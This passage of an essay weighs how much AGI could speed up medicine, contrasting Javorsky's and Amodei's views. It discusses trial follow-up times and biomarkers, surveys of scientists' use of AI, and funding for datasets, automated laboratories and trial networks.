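Much of the difference between Javorsky and Amodei is in emphasis. Amodei concedes that a cure for cancer may take some minimum time no matter how intelligent its designers are, and Javorsky thinks AI already helps with designing molecules, predicting side effects and reading scans. Both want better measurements and quicker trials. They can agree on more than the titles of their pieces suggest, because Javorsky is mostly writing about what to do for patients before superintelligence exists, while Amodei is writing about the decade after it arrives.

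Javorsky and Amodei disagree about whether science is short of talent. Javorsky says there are already more brilliant scientists than laboratories can support. If so, a million AI scientists would compete for the same laboratory benches. Amodei thinks exceptional insight is scarce, even if trained researchers aren't. Both could be right, because a field can have more than enough people to run experiments and still lack people who can see which experiments matter most. The history of CRISPR supports Amodei here. Javorsky cites estimates that medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, but this is weaker evidence, since more knowledge doesn't necessarily mean more insight.

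Amodei also writes that death rates from cancer have fallen for decades, while Javorsky's summary calls cancer mortality largely flat. They may be using different measures. If the population is growing and getting older, the number of deaths can stay level while the rate falls.

The disagreement that matters most for the deployment lag is about trials. In August 2026, Transformer reported that Amodei wanted regulators to prepare for many drugs that "work really well out of the blue". Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, replied that a better drug doesn't necessarily take less time to prove. If doctors want to know how many patients stay free of cancer for five years, they have to wait five years. In the example with 400 recruits a year, with five years of follow-up added, the weak drug's trial would last nine years and the strong drug's a little over five.

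Teslo's objection applies to some cancers more than others. About four in five patients with oesophageal cancer die within five years, so a trial of a drug that saved nearly all of them would show a clear benefit well before five years had passed. A drug that prevented cancer in healthy people would take much longer to test, because few of them would develop cancer in the first few years even without it. Amodei's one-year estimate is therefore believable for a highly effective treatment of a fast-moving disease, but not for prevention or ageing.

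A biomarker could shorten the wait. If a blood test taken after three months reliably predicted which patients would be alive in five years, regulators could approve a drug based on the test. Both Amodei and Javorsky hope for this. But researchers first have to show that the test predicts survival, which requires patients whose survival is already known. If earlier trials had stored blood samples, an AGI might find the right biomarker in an afternoon. Otherwise, it would have to wait for results from new patients.

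Some readers think even Amodei is too cautious. One commenter on LessWrong's *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the limits he describes are unavoidable. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects AI to get around many of them over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with better tests on cells. But researchers would have to check those tests against results in people before trusting them, so progress would probably be slower in the first few years after AGI than later.

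### What scientists report so far

Scientists already have very capable AI assistants, and their experience gives some idea of which parts of research speed up. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combines about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. It sorts all three by scientific task to show where AI was being used.

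Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Mihai Codreanu, adds that nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, and closer to a third did in the physical sciences and engineering.

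Checking AI's work also takes time. Codreanu told Scientific American that 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps a little over five.

These are self-reports, and Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A growing backlog also doesn't prove that discoveries are being lost, because the study didn't measure how good the untested hypotheses were. Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering, but if most were poor, the laboratories would be right not to test them.

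*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), also found that scientists use AI largely for desk work. It analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, and reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. By Amdahl's law, faster reading and writing can't shorten a project much if most of its time goes on experiments. Even so, 98% of the scientists who answered the study's survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

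### Why checking matters so much

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains that easy checking has helped AI so much in mathematics because a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result may answer only part of the question.

Suppose one idea in 10,000 is right. A computer that checks one idea a second will find a right one in under three hours, on average. A laboratory that tests 50 ideas a week will need almost four years. If a better model raises the share of right ideas to one in 100, the laboratory will need only two weeks. So intelligence can make up for slow experiments if it leads to much better guesses.

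Some early evidence suggests that AI can guess well. Google DeepMind describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two from his own expertise, and the Co-Scientist agent chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of his drugs worked, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. The comparison covers only five drugs and one scientist, and the tests used cells in a laboratory rather than patients. Still, better choices got more out of the same number of experiments, which is the kind of gain Amodei has in mind.

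Running more experiments is harder. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Scientific American that the experiments robots can automate are mostly certain kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much more difficult. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still can't match the human hand. He thinks superintelligence could help fix this, but according to Transformer, building robots that can handle newborn mice is likely to take years, if not decades.

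### Paying for what any AI would need

If missing data and slow tests hold back today's AI and would also hold back AGI, a funder can work on both problems without knowing when AGI will come. The earlier argument about lead times for a single dataset also applies to laboratories and trials.

The clearest example of such an investment is UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for more than 20 years and recorded scans and thousands of measurements of their bodies. Javorsky credits it for the recent news that AI can predict Alzheimer's disease ten years early. The prediction used ordinary machine learning, and the valuable part was the record of people who had been healthy when the project began. An AGI couldn't collect 20 years of such records in its first year, however intelligent it was.

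Trial reform would also help patients no matter when AGI arrives. If better rules and biomarkers took two years off every drug's path to patients, the foundation's antibiotic would arrive two years sooner, and so would an AGI's. However, if regulators save the time by accepting weaker evidence, some patients will take drugs that don't work. Javorsky's plan depends on regulators withdrawing such drugs, and she admits that they have enforced this poorly.

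Several programmes already follow this strategy, at least in part. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, runs one called the Launch Sequence. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* describes the aim as finding which technologies the United States should build, and in what order, to get AI's benefits sooner and have defences ready in time. The programme began in August 2025 with a collection of essays proposing specific projects, including one to map the wiring of a mammal's brain. According to IFP's *The Launch Sequence*, the institute pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for a good idea that someone else develops. These payments cover the plans, so other funders would have to pay for the laboratories.

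A US senator who endorsed the work hopes to make science ten times faster by 2030. At that speed, a drug that takes 12 years to go from first idea to approval would take about 14 months. Faster discovery alone couldn't achieve this, so a programme with this goal would need to put much of its effort into trials.

The US government's Genesis Mission has more money. It aims to connect Department of Energy laboratories with universities and AI companies so that researchers can test what their models propose. In summer 2026, the American Institute of Physics reported awards to 278 projects. The largest award, $60 million over three years for work on AI and nuclear energy, is about a fifth of the total, so the total must be around $300 million. The other 277 projects would get less than $1 million each on average, which can pay for a useful dataset but probably not a new automated laboratory.

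The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of automated laboratories. It has also started a programme called X-Labs, which will begin with scientific instruments, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If Amodei is right that new ways of measuring drive most progress in biology, instruments are a good place to start.

Other projects aim to predict how cells respond to drugs or genetic changes without a laboratory experiment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes these "virtual cell" models, such as the Arc Institute's STATE. Greka argues in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology* that such predictions need new, high-quality data, and proposes to collect it by studying mechanisms that several diseases share. In the Stanford report, a genetics model with 200 million parameters (the adjustable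 numbers inside a neural network) outperformed one with 40 billion, which suggests that a lack of computing power isn't the main obstacle.

Governments still find it easier to buy computers than automated laboratories. Roytburg (2025), in *The U.S. just bet $1 billion that AI supercomputers can turn most*, reported a US partnership to build supercomputers in the hope of making most cancers manageable within eight years. The scientist Trey Ideker told Roytburg that AI and big data could make "a massive dent in cancer" in that time, but AI alone wouldn't solve it. The partnership is worth ten times the National Science Foundation's network of automated laboratories.

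### What AGI might do better itself

One objection to building all this now is that AGI could build it faster, or might need something different. The cost of reading DNA has fallen by several orders of magnitude over the past couple of decades, so a funder who waited could have bought far more data for the same money. AGI might bring similar savings. It might also invent an instrument that measures cells much more precisely than today's, or design laboratories that don't need the robots of 2026.

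This is a good objection to spending heavily on anything whose main obstacle is cost or skill. If a dataset is slow to collect because technicians can process only a few samples a day, AGI could probably speed up the work, so the funder should buy only the data that today's researchers will use soon. The same applies to automated laboratories. A modest one could justify its cost by helping current projects and showing which tasks are hard for robots, but a building full of specialised machines might be out of date within a few years.

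The objection is much weaker when research is slow because time has to pass. A 20-year health study that starts in 2026 will finish four years before one that AGI starts in 2030. Its researchers can also freeze blood and tissue samples, so that AGI could measure them again with whatever instrument it invents. Storing samples is a fairly cheap way for a funder to prepare for a future AI without knowing what it will measure.

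The antibiotic foundation's best investment of this kind may be in trials. Infections develop within days or weeks, so a trial doesn't need years of follow-up, and an AGI's antibiotic could reach patients sooner than its cancer drug. But the trial needs enough patients with the right resistant infection, and they may be scattered across many hospitals. A permanent network of hospitals ready to enrol them would speed up trials of the foundation's own drug in the early 2030s and of an AGI's drug whenever it came.
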